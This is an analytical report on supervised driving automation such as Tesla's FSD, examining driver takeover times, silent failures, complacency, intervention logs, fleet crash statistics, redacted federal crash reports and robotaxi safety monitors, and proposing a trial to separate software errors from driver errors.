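*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) also warns against relying on averages. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. They calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Those drivers were presumably trained testers, which could explain their fast responses. Even a driver who responded that quickly would start to act only as the wheel reached the edge of the narrow road.

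### Warnings and silent failures

In studies that tested drivers both with and without a takeover request, drivers were an average of 0.58 seconds faster with the request. When all the studies are pooled, drivers appear faster without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds). But those studies involve different kinds of system and levels of urgency, so the comparison within each study is better evidence of what a warning does.

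In the few studies that compared them, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual warning. This makes Tesla's decision to remove the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert more worrying, although a driver already watching the road may be slowed less than the participants were.

A warning must also come early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations where lane keeping failed. One car asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. These warnings were of little use, since even the fastest average takeover time in the meta-analysis was 0.69 seconds.

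In a silent failure, drivers have only the road and the car's movement to alert them. Mole and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where twenty people supervised a car at 29 km/h on a road much like a mountain lane, a 3-metre-wide bend with a radius of 80 metres. During each 15-second trial, the car began to steer slightly wrong. In the most severe failure, it went straight on and would have left the road after 2.2 seconds. A line fitted to the results gives an average response time of about 1.1 seconds for this failure. Drivers left the road in 0.25 percent of all trials.

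These drivers had major advantages. They knew the car would make errors, they each did 192 trials, and they had little else to look at. The researchers also treated the car as a single point in the middle of the road. A real car 1.9 metres wide has 0.55 metres to spare on each side of a 3-metre road, so in the most severe failure its wheel would cross the edge after about 1.4 seconds instead of 2.2. Some of the drivers who stayed on the road in the simulator would probably have put a wheel over the edge in a real car.

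| Average time to the driver's first action | Outer wheel on the narrow road | Space left on the motorway shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s (severe silent failures that drivers expected) | At the edge | 3.3 m |
| 2.1 s (all Level 2 studies) | 0.5 m past it | 2.8 m |
| 2.4 s (all studies without a warning) | 0.7 m past it | 2.6 m |
| 3.1 s (after a warning, in the visibility study) | 1.0 m past it | 2.3 m |

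Mole and colleagues then predicted that a car that suddenly stopped turning would leave its lane after 1.6 seconds on a typical rural bend at 60 mph (97 km/h), and after 2.7 seconds on an ordinary motorway bend at 70 mph. If surprise delayed the driver by one more second, the car would leave its lane in more than 75 percent of these failures. The extra second comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that people took over about a second faster the second time than the first.

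This is a model's prediction, but an experiment produced a similar result. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of the field, describes a study in which 75 percent of participants could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning. The matching percentages are a coincidence, since the situations differed, but both results suggest that an unexpected silent failure is far harder to correct than the simulator trials alone imply.

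Drivers also steer more sharply when they respond late. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, halving the time left before the car would leave the road made drivers turn the wheel about 1.8 times as far. Steering that sharply may work on dry asphalt, but on loose gravel it could turn a small drift into a skid.

### The first seconds after taking over

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected data on 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers, mostly in North America. They examined 6,206 of these in detail, leaving out those in which the driver took over only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

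In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The researchers estimated that half of the conflicts took more than 2.1 seconds to resolve.

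Many of the drivers may have had the situation under control even while the time to collision was still falling. Suppose a car is 25 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second. Braking at 2 m/s² is just enough to avoid a collision, but the time to collision keeps falling until the car brakes at 4 m/s².

A takeover that would be in time on asphalt can be too late on gravel. In the same example, on an 18 percent gravel descent with a friction coefficient of 0.35, the car can slow at only about 1.7 m/s², so it would hit the slower vehicle even if the driver braked as hard as possible from the moment of takeover.

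Wang and Zhou also looked at what makes drivers step in. They built a model of human braking from the drivers' behaviour after takeovers and compared it with how the assisted car had approached the vehicle ahead. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than it would have under the model. The effect was modest, but it suggests that drivers notice when the car brakes later than they would. The system stayed on in most of the 1,887 approaches they compared. The recordings don't show whether those drivers had missed a problem or had no reason to step in, so the study can't measure how often drivers fail to notice.

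### Drivers who watched and did not act

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all of whom worked at Volvo Cars, tested 106 people on a closed track. The participants supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes, and then the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Nearly three in ten drivers hit the object even though they were looking at it.

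The researchers explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 39 percent. The figure also combines results for both objects, one of which was a garbage bag that some drivers may have judged harmless.

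Victor and colleagues conclude that many drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to avoid it. On a mountain road, a driver could make the same mistake with a fallen rock, particularly if the car had already steered round several that day.

Drivers also seem to react later when supervising than when driving themselves. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers using a hands-off system braked or steered later than those driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers began to respond before the hazard fully developed. A supervisor has less reason to respond early, since the car may slow down by itself.

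### The Zhejiang University videos

Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, studied whether people can recognise trouble before it happens. They collected 490 owners' videos from five online platforms and kept 277 clips of about 30 seconds. Each clip contained one "micro accident", their term for an abnormal event short of a serious crash, such as weaving, taking the wrong fork or braking hard for an obstacle. They describe the systems as Level 3, but the drivers had to monitor the car, which makes the systems Level 2 under SAE International's standard.

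According to the paper's highlights, two-thirds of drivers failed to recognise the risk beforehand. These drivers were online survey workers with driving licences, not the people driving in the videos. They watched clips that stopped 0.4 seconds before the event, and expected something to go wrong in only 61 of 189 responses.

This is weak evidence about drivers. The viewers could not feel the car move, and some events, such as another vehicle cutting in, may have given no sign 0.4 seconds earlier. The survey also included no clips of uneventful driving, so it is unclear whether the 61 had spotted a problem or would have expected one in any clip. But the survey told viewers to judge the risk, and a real driver may be less suspicious after an uneventful hour. Recognising a problem 0.4 seconds ahead would also be too late on most narrow roads.

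Viewers rated an incident as more likely when the car's screen showed that it had misread the lane lines (4.78 on a seven-point scale) than when the screen looked normal (3.94). A normal-looking screen may wrongly reassure people, and in *Silence Is Not Assurance* the display often failed to report markings that were hard to detect.

The highlights also list rural roads and complex intersections as the greatest challenges. Events in the clips from rural roads were more likely to involve faulty lane changes, turns and route choices. Unclear lane lines and blocked cameras were associated with these mistakes and with weaving.

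The study can't show that incidents are more frequent on rural roads, because the researchers discarded videos of normal driving. Their statistical model only sorts incidents into four types, with 74 percent accuracy. The researchers labelled mountain roads separately but don't discuss any results for them. They also acknowledge that owners may be more willing to upload the car's mistakes than their own.

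### Better software and less practised drivers

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to, so the human operator has to deal with the situations the machine cannot handle, which are often the hardest. The operator also gets less practice, because the machine does the everyday work.

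Improving an automated system can make its operator's job harder, because the remaining failures become rarer and more unusual. Victor and colleagues argue that as driving automation improves, drivers pay less attention and become less able to resume control. Better software is not necessarily more dangerous overall, because it also makes fewer errors.

An owner who has only supervised the system through a thousand hairpins may have felt the car begin to run wide once or twice. They know the feeling less well than someone who has steered through that many, yet they must correct it on the first attempt. Drivers do improve with practice, and people were one second faster on their second takeover. But a system that rarely fails gives drivers little practice unless they train on a track or in a simulator.

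Drivers also seem to pay less attention over weeks of use. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed twenty volunteers for a month, ten of whom drove a Volvo with lane centring. By the end, those ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel. The group was too small for a precise estimate, and the study did not test whether they would have reacted more slowly to a failure.

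*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) cites earlier studies showing that drivers may spend more time looking away from the road when partial automation is on. A two-second glance at the screen usually has no consequences on a motorway, so drivers have little reason to give up the habit before they turn onto a narrower road.

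### Whether a frightening road keeps drivers alert

Bainbridge's argument applies best to dull work, but a driver supervising a car beside a 200-metre drop will probably be frightened enough to watch the road, hold the wheel and put the phone away. Drivers might therefore supervise better on obviously dangerous roads than on a quiet motorway.

Some evidence suggests that drivers take over sooner when they can anticipate a failure. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail. Before these failures, the drivers changed how they monitored the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when a failure was unpredictable. In the few studies Zhang and colleagues found on anticipation, drivers who could expect a takeover request responded 0.54 seconds faster.

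Xiang and colleagues found that viewers' sense of risk depended much more on how serious an accident would be than on how likely it was. A steep drop should therefore make people cautious even if the software rarely makes a mistake there.

The recordings in *Silence Is Not Assurance* may support the same conclusion. Drivers seemed to be in control in 78 percent of the seconds when a warning was missing, but in only 48 percent of the seconds when the display and openpilot both indicated that the lane was visible. However, most of the missing warnings were in sharp turns, which may increase the steering force that the researchers took as a sign of control, even if the driver is no more alert.

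A frightened driver still doesn't know where the software will fail. DeGuzman's participants had learned which situations to watch for, but a driver can't use a drop beside the road to predict failures, because it is there at every bend, including those the car takes well. Fear also doesn't help on a road that looks harmless, such as the pale highway where one car drifted towards a truck.

Fear may also fade, since an owner who has crossed the same pass twenty times without trouble will probably find it less frightening than on the first day. In the experiment by Victor and colleagues, drivers crashed after the car had driven reliably for 30 minutes, even some who were still watching the road.

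Even an alert driver may be too slow to take over on the narrow road at 36 km/h. Anticipation saved drivers about half a second in experiments, but a car drifts off the narrow road about six seconds sooner than it drifts across the motorway shoulder. At 18 km/h, the same 3-degree error leaves 2.3 seconds. This is slightly more than the average Level 2 takeover time, but it is too short for a slow driver and leaves an average driver little time to steer back.

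None of these experiments tested the argument directly. A simulator study could do so by comparing drivers beside a drop with drivers beside a flat field, giving both groups the same steering error and the same time before the car reaches the edge of the road. Half of each group would first supervise the system on that road twenty times without a failure. If drivers beside the drop still responded sooner after those twenty drives, the argument would be much stronger. Danger plausibly improves attention on the first few drives, but there is little evidence that the improvement lasts or that it gives drivers enough time to take over.

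### Cameras and steering sensors

Cars monitor the supervising driver in two main ways. A torque sensor measures the twisting force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel, so it can detect a hand on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. A cabin camera tracks the driver's head and eyes to estimate whether they are facing the road. If either detects signs of inattention, the car can show a message, sound an alarm or eventually stop assisting.

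Both methods miss some inattentive drivers. In the research study *Adaptive automation*, the eye tracker sometimes lost track of the driver's eyes, and it had more trouble with some people than with others. Makers also decide how strict the monitoring is. Tesla claims in its version 15 release notes, as reproduced by Teslarati, that its camera-based monitoring now works in more situations but is less strict in the driver profiles that choose higher speeds. Less strict monitoring may reduce false alarms, but it could also let drivers look away from the road for longer at higher speeds, when the car travels further during each glance.

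The experiment by Victor and colleagues is good evidence that reminders improve the behaviour these sensors measure, but that this is not enough to prevent crashes. The drivers looked at the road and held the wheel, yet more than a quarter of them still crashed. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a rock, but not whether the driver understands that the car is going to hit it.

Monitoring may still shorten takeover times by keeping drivers from doing other things. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Preventing that delay could let a driver take over in time on a motorway, where the driver has several seconds. On the narrow road, even an undistracted driver often takes too long.

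One alternative is for the person to drive manually while software stands by as a backup. An eye tracker monitors the driver, and the software takes control only when the driver is distracted. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology with 91 participants, de Winter and his colleagues compared this arrangement with supervising an automated car. The backup arrangement addresses Bainbridge's objection because the driver keeps practising. On an unmarked road, however, the software would still need to follow the road while the driver looked away.

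Another option is to show the driver what the car is about to do. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a paper on silent failures, cites earlier research in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses. If the projection showed the path running off the outside of a hairpin two seconds before the car got there, the driver could brake before the car drifted. Tesla's version 15 displays what the software plans to do on the car's screen, so the driver has to look away from the road to see it.

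## How supervision changes test results and crash records

A supervising driver prevents some crashes and causes others, so a crash record describes the software and the driver together. A simple model separates what each contributes:

crash rate = f × m + h

Here f is how often the software makes an error that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in, and m is the share of those errors that the driver misses or reacts to too late. The last term, h, is the rate of crashes the driver causes while supervising, for instance by jerking the wheel on gravel when the car was on a safe path. The model leaves out crashes that neither the driver nor the software could have prevented, such as another car running into the back of a Tesla waiting at a red light.

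The numbers in this table are invented, with h set to zero.

| Software and driver | Failures needing a driver | Share missed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, attentive driver | One per 100 km | 0.1% | One per 100,000 km |
| Better software, less attentive driver | One per 1,000 km | 2% | One per 50,000 km |
| Better software, attentive driver | One per 1,000 km | 0.1% | One per 1,000,000 km |
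| Excellent software, sleeping driver | One per 200,000 km | 100% | One per 200,000 km |

Software that fails a tenth as often can lead to twice as many crashes if its driver misses 2 percent of the failures instead of 0.1 percent. Crashes increase only if the share of missed failures grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls, which in this example means the driver must miss more than 1 percent. Once the software fails less than once per 100,000 km, even a driver who misses every failure has fewer crashes than an attentive driver using the old software.

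On a narrow mountain road, a wheel can reach the edge in about a second, so even an attentive driver may be too late to correct half of the steering failures. Inattention can at most double that share, so software that fails a tenth as often would cut these crashes at least fivefold, even if the driver stopped paying attention. Inattention does the most harm on wide roads, where an alert driver would have had time to act.

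### Needed, precautionary and mistaken interventions

An intervention was needed if the car would otherwise have crashed or crossed a limit the tester had set beforehand. It was precautionary if the car would have coped but the driver could not have known that in time. It was mistaken if the driver misread a situation the car was visibly handling well.

When a driver brakes for a van on a blind bend, the braking is needed if the car would otherwise have hit the van, and precautionary if the car was about to stop by itself. If the car was already pulling into a passing place and the braking left it in the van's way, the driver made a mistake, and a resulting collision would belong under h.

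A raw count of interventions depends on how close to danger the driver lets the car get before stepping in. Suppose a car takes 100 bends above a drop. Without intervention, its outer wheel would come within half a metre of the edge on 20 bends. On 3 of those it would come within 20 centimetres, and on 1 of those 3 it would go over. A nervous driver who steps in at half a metre records 20 interventions, while a calm one who waits until 20 centimetres records 3. The same software looks nearly seven times as bad in the nervous driver's log, although only one intervention in each log kept the car on the road.

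The road also affects how readily drivers intervene. Beside a cliff, most people would grab the wheel at a drift they would tolerate beside a flat field. Raw counts of interventions therefore exaggerate how difficult dangerous roads are for the software.

### Replaying an intervention in simulation

A developer can estimate whether an intervention was needed by replaying it in a simulator. The replay uses the car's logged position, speed and camera images up to the moment the driver took over. From that point, the same software version drives the simulated car without the driver, a model controls the other road users, and the developer checks whether the car crashes.

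A replay is most reliable in its first moments, when the simulated car is still close to where the real one was. After that, the simulator has to generate camera images from places the real car never reached, and the software may find an artificial gravel edge easier or harder to detect than the real one. The simulator also has to model the van, whose driver would have reacted to a car that kept coming. If the simulated van always brakes, most interventions will look precautionary, and if it never brakes, many more will look needed.

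Grip alone can change the result. On Lickskillet Road's steepest descent, a slightly lower friction value adds 8 metres to the braking distance, enough to turn a safe stop into a collision. A developer can account for this by running the replay 100 times with slightly different friction values and van speeds. If 30 runs end in a crash, the intervention should count as 0.3 of a failure.

Even a perfect replay would cover only the moments when a driver stepped in. It would miss an unnoticed error that caused no harm because the oncoming lane happened to be empty. Outsiders also can't check the result without the maker's software.

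### Disengagement reports and owners' logs

California has for years required companies that test automated cars on its roads to report disengagements in which the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Each company judges which takeovers were necessary for safety, and two companies may classify the same takeover differently. A company that wants a low number can also test on easy streets or, more dangerously, encourage its drivers to wait longer before taking over. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so its owners' interventions don't appear in these reports.

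Some owners log their own disengagements on a website called the FSD Community Tracker. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving data makes Elon Musk lower expectations* (2024) reports that over 24,000 miles with version 12.3.6, drivers averaged 28 miles between all disengagements and 181 miles between critical ones. About 85 percent of the disengagements were therefore not critical. Electrek explains that some drivers disengaged because they were frustrated or uncomfortable.

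Counting only critical disengagements removes much of the effect of drivers' nerve but leaves very few events. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk had praised a rise in the tracker from 85 to 724 highway miles per critical intervention. According to Electrek (2025), owners had logged only 8,000 miles with the new version by then. They can have had at most about 11 critical interventions on highways in those miles, so the true average distance between interventions could have been from about 400 to 1,500 miles. When the logged mileage had nearly doubled, the figure fell to 624 miles.

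A better method is to compare the same owners before and after an update, because a driver's nervousness then affects both counts of interventions. One owner did this in 2024 and concluded that version 12.5 was about four times safer than 12.3. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD 12.5 Shows Massive Improvement, Testers Say* (2024) quotes another owner who pointed out that only about 12 testers with the newer computer had reported data before the update. The method also assumes that drivers stay equally nervous, but an owner who has come to trust the car over a year will step in less often even if the software hasn't changed.

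In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth extracted data on 387 testers to explain why the tracker's best-known figure rose sharply with version 14.1 and then dropped. The peak of 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement came from a handful of drives by early users. As more owners reported, the overall figure settled at about 1,950 miles by June 2026, roughly five times the 395 miles of a late version 13 release. Excluding testers with under 50 miles hardly changed the results, so inexperienced testers probably did not cause the drop. Only 17 testers had usable data on both versions, and for 12 of them the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose or held steady.

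Roth also found that 76 percent of the version 14 records had no critical disengagement, and took this as a sign of reliable software. It could equally mean that most testers had not driven far. At one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, about three-quarters of people who each drove 500 miles would have none.

The same analysis divides Tesla's 5.3 million miles per major crash by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. This ratio is an unreliable estimate of how often drivers miss dangerous failures. Many critical disengagements would not have led to a major crash, which makes the drivers look better than they are, but many of the crashes were probably another driver's fault, which makes them look worse. The ratio would also change if drivers paid less attention, so it is a poor basis for Roth's forecasts.

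### The version 15 claim

When Tesla began releasing version 15 in November 2026, it made three claims that sound alike. In release notes reproduced by Teslarati, it credited a new vision component with "improving the critical intervention rate by 25x". In a post on X, it promised 25 times better handling of safety-critical cases. Phil Duan, who helps lead Tesla's self-driving work, wrote that version 15 is 25 times safer than version 14 "across the fleet".

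*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or stated what it measured the 25-fold improvement against. In *Tesla (Quick Take)*, the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown similarly says that without a baseline, the number is "a claim to test rather than bank".

Tesla published the number as the first customers were receiving the software, so those customers can't have driven the millions of miles that Duan says are needed to notice the difference. The number probably came from Tesla's own test drivers, replays of recorded drives, or both.

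If Tesla tested version 15 by replaying cases in which version 14 had failed, the result could be accurate for those cases but overstate the overall improvement. Suppose version 14 needs 50 critical interventions per 100,000 miles, and version 15 avoids all but 2 of them. Version 15 is then 25 times better on those cases. But if it also makes 5 new critical errors per 100,000 miles in places where version 14 drove well, it needs 7 interventions in total, and the overall improvement is about sevenfold.

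Tesla had promised that version 13 would go five to six times further between necessary interventions than version 12.5, but Electrek calculated 2.7 times from the owners' logs in the tracker. The tracker is too unreliable to establish the exact number, but it gives little reason to trust the next multiple Tesla claims.

Duan's claim about safety is stronger than the one about interventions, because cutting failures to a twenty-fifth would cut crashes by as much only if drivers missed the same share of failures as before and caused no crashes themselves. The tracker's figure of one critical intervention every 1,950 miles would become one every 49,000 miles, or about one every four years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. Few people would be ready to intervene when the need is so rare. Tesla also relaxed its driver monitoring in version 15, so a change in the crash rate after that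 update could come from the software, the drivers or both.

Outsiders could test the claim with a few hundred owners. About 150,000 miles without a critical intervention would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one per 49,000 miles. The outsiders would also need Tesla's definition of a critical intervention, or at least their own, applied to both versions.

### Tesla's fleet comparison

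Tesla's strongest evidence is its fleet-wide crash record. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports figures Tesla published in October 2026 for twelve months of driving in North America. With FSD engaged, the cars covered 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, meaning those that set off an airbag or another single-use restraint.

| Group | Miles per major collision |
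|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6.0 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.0 million |
| Older Tesla driven manually, without those features | 0.85 million |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 0.66 million |

Tesla advertises FSD as nine times safer than a human by comparing the first and last rows. But manually driven Teslas with active safety features also do three times better than the average, so FSD can account for at most the remaining factor of three. The other factor of three comes from the cars, the people who buy them, and differences in how Tesla and the government count crashes.

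The counting differences are large. Tesla says it estimated the US average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, counting every vehicle involved. This makes the average driver look worse, because a car with a scratched bumper counts in the average if the other car was towed, while a Tesla with the same scratch does not count. Crashes that nobody reports to the police have the opposite effect, and Tesla concedes that such gaps could skew the average in either direction. It considers the comparison within its own fleet the most valid, which seems right.

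Even within Tesla's fleet, FSD and manual driving are used on different mixes of roads. In the January to October 2025 figures on Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, highways accounted for 63 percent of FSD miles but only 46 percent of manual miles, and they have the fewest major collisions per mile. Overall, FSD had 61 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving. If the FSD cars had driven the same mix of roads as the manual cars and kept their own collision rate on each type of road, the difference would have been 48 percent.

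The remaining 48 percent still partly reflects differences in cars and owners. The FSD group on the dashboard includes only cars with Tesla's newer computer, while the manual group includes all Teslas with active safety features, even much older ones. Owners who pay $99 a month for FSD may also differ from other owners in age, income or caution.

Drivers can also make FSD's crash rate look better than that of manual driving by switching the system off in bad conditions. Suppose FSD and manual driving are equally safe, with one major collision per million miles in good conditions and five in bad. If 20 percent of manual miles but only 5 percent of FSD miles are in bad conditions, the overall rates are 1.8 for manual driving and 1.2 for FSD. FSD then appears a third safer even though it prevented no crashes. Conditions also vary within each road type, so comparing highways and local roads separately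 would not remove the effect.

This matters most for small roads. Local access roads account for 11 percent of manual miles but only 4 percent of FSD miles, which suggests that many drivers turn the system off there or never turn it on. Tesla defines these as roads people use only to reach an address, typically at under 30 km/h. A gravel drive to a farmhouse would fit, but a mountain pass with through traffic might be grouped with town streets in a busier category.

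Tesla partly accounts for late takeovers by attributing a crash to FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact. If a driver takes over because a bend looks bad and slides off the road eight seconds later, the crash counts as manual. A longer window would include that crash, but it would also blame FSD for more crashes that the driver alone caused.

### Tesla's case and its critics' case

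In Tesla's favor, its dataset is large, the same sensors record both groups, and the company counts every crash regardless of fault. The Dutch vehicle authority took part in a months-long audit of the 2024 and 2025 data, but nobody has independently audited the October 2026 figures.

The dashboard also provides some evidence against the fear that better software leads to more crashes by making drivers complacent. From 2024 to 2025, the rate of major collisions with FSD fell by 43 percent on urban collector roads, the busier streets within towns, while the rate for manual driving in comparable cars hardly changed. Tesla also reports that drivers disengaged the system less often over this period. If complacency had outweighed the improvement in software, crashes on these streets should have risen. On highways, where drivers lose attention most easily, the rate rose by 17 percent, but this change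 is small enough to be due to chance.

Critics reply that all of this data comes from Tesla and describes supervised driving. The Next Web makes both points about an earlier figure of 5.3 million miles per crash. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports that US senators were also asking for proof.

Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the record is getting worse, based on federal reports of crashes in which a Tesla's driver assistance was on and its airbags deployed. From January to September 2026, there were 414 such crashes off highways, up 186 percent in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent. Motorhead says that crashes grew faster than miles driven. Motorhead also reports that the off-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36 to 42 percent. At the dashboard's 2025 rates, that shift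 alone would raise the overall collision rate by about 7 percent, even if the software got no worse on any road.

Tesla's own figure moved the other way, rising from 5.3 million miles per major collision in an earlier edition to 6.0 million in October. Motorhead accuses Tesla of understating crashes in its reports, but the 1,579 crashes Tesla reported in twelve months represent a higher rate than the federal count of 950 in nine months. Part of the difference is because Tesla's total also covers Canada and Mexico. The federal count doesn't distinguish FSD from Autopilot, so it is weak evidence about either.

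The fleet data make it fairly likely that owners are at least as safe using FSD where they choose to as they are driving themselves. A selection effect like the one in the example would explain much, but not all, of the 48 percent. But the data provide little evidence about how safe the same owners would be if they left the system on where they now switch it off.

### Redacted federal records

Federal crash reports could help answer that question if they described the crashes. A carmaker must report a crash to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle was towed. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) finds that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85 percent of the industry's total. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts a record 236 for July 2026,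 including four fatal crashes.

Tesla's customers probably drive more assisted miles than anyone else's, as Lambert acknowledges, so its large share of reported crashes is not evidence that its system is worse. The larger problem is that Tesla blacks out the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. A researcher studying a crash on an unmarked road would need these three items most. Tesla has withheld the description in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

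Lambert identifies some cases by matching the city, vehicle, speed and time in a report to local news. In August 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. Police said the Tesla driver had lost control, but *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) shows that Tesla had marked the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" in its report. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers further matches from the same investigation.

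These matches show that the system was on shortly before the crash, but not who caused it. The software may have steered off the road, or the driver may have overridden it badly 20 seconds later. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* discusses two Teslas that stopped on busy freeways and were hit. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or it may have stopped correctly because the driver had fallen ill or asleep. Because the descriptions are blacked out, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the software failed or worked correctly.

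### Insurance studies

Insurers have crash data that don't depend on the carmaker. Their researchers compare claims for the same model with and without partial automation, adjusting for the driver's age, location and similar factors. This avoids comparing new cars with old ones, and the comparison includes crashes even if the driver had switched the system off ten seconds earlier.

IIHS and its sister institute for claims data published studies of Nissan and BMW cars in 2024. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what automatic braking and similar features already did. The partial automation in those cars was much simpler than today's FSD, so the result may not apply to FSD.

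Claims records also don't show whether the system was on at the time. If owners use it for a tenth of their driving and it halves their crashes during that time, total claims fall by only about 5 percent, which is easy to miss. Researchers can check for other differences between cars with and without the system by comparing their crashes on streets where it doesn't work. If the equipped cars have fewer crashes there too, something other than the automation is responsible. To study gravel roads and mountain passes, researchers would need claims that record the type of road, and few insurers have reason to collect that information.

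### Robotaxis with and without safety monitors

Tesla's robotaxis offer the closest thing to a comparison of crash rates with and without a supervisor. Until January 2026, each robotaxi in Austin carried a safety monitor, an employee in the front passenger seat who could step in. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one per 55,000 miles. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in the nearly 2 million miles that Tesla's fully driverless cars had covered by September 2026, or about one per 83,000 miles.

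| Tesla robotaxis | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With safety monitors, 2025 | 9 | 500,000 | 18 | 8 to 34 |
| Driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 12 | 8 to 18 |

The driverless cars crashed less often per mile, but this doesn't show that monitors were useless. The ranges overlap, so the difference could be chance. Tesla also had months to improve the software before removing the monitors, and it probably removed them first where the cars drove best. Boshouwers points out in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that the monitors had presumably prevented some crashes. To find out how many, Tesla would have to run the same software on the same streets in the same months, with monitors in half the cars.

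Taking the human driver out of the car has also not eliminated human error. In five of the robotaxi crashes that Motorhead examined, a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself, so the software had failed safely before the operator hit something. Tesla still reported the system as "verified engaged" in all five. Anyone judging the software by those reports would blame it for crashes that happened under human control.

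Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 125 million miles with fewer collisions than human drivers, according to Boshouwers. This record shows that a car can be safe without a supervisor on mapped city streets, but not whether a supervisor would have made it safer.

### A trial that separates software from supervision

To measure the terms of the model separately, a tester needs three groups of drives on the same roads in the same weeks. The tester randomly assigns which roads owners drive manually and which they drive with the system on. Trained testers then drive all the roads with the same software version and step in only at a fixed limit, such as a wheel within 20 centimetres of the road's edge or a speed too high to stop within the visible distance.

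Crashes are too rare to count, so the tester counts how often each group crosses the limit. The results might look like this:

| Group | Limit crossings per 1,000 km |
|---|---|
| Owners driving manually | 12 |
| Trained testers, system on | 20 |
| Owners supervising the system | 8 |

The trained testers' result measures the software, which in this example does worse than the owners driving by themselves, but the owners do best when they supervise it. If, according to the logs, the software caused 5 of the owners' 8 supervised crossings and the owners caused the other 3, then the owners missed 5 of about 20 software errors. So m is 25 percent and h is 3 per 1,000 km. Supervised driving would become worse than manual driving if the owners missed more than 45 percent of the software's errors, because 0.45 × 20 + 3 = 12, the manual rate.

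The trial also shows how misleading an intervention count can be. The supervising owners prevented about 15 limit crossings per 1,000 km. If they stepped in 40 times over that distance, the other 25 interventions were precautionary or mistaken. Counting every intervention as a software error would then give 40 errors, when there were about 20.

Some owners will switch the system off on a frightening bend. The tester should still count those kilometres in the supervised group, because the test is meant to measure what happens when people have the system available on such a road. Leaving them out would bring back the selection effect that weakens the fleet comparison. The tester should also report how often owners switched the system off, because they then face fewer software errors than the trained testers and the estimate of m becomes less precise.

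In the example, 1,000 km per group would not be enough, because the difference between 12 and 8 crossings could easily be due to chance. At the same rates, 10,000 km per group would give 120 and 80 crossings, and the tester could be 95 percent confident that supervision with the system cut crossings by about 12 to 50 percent. Those kilometres should come from many roads, since repeated drives on a few roads add little information.

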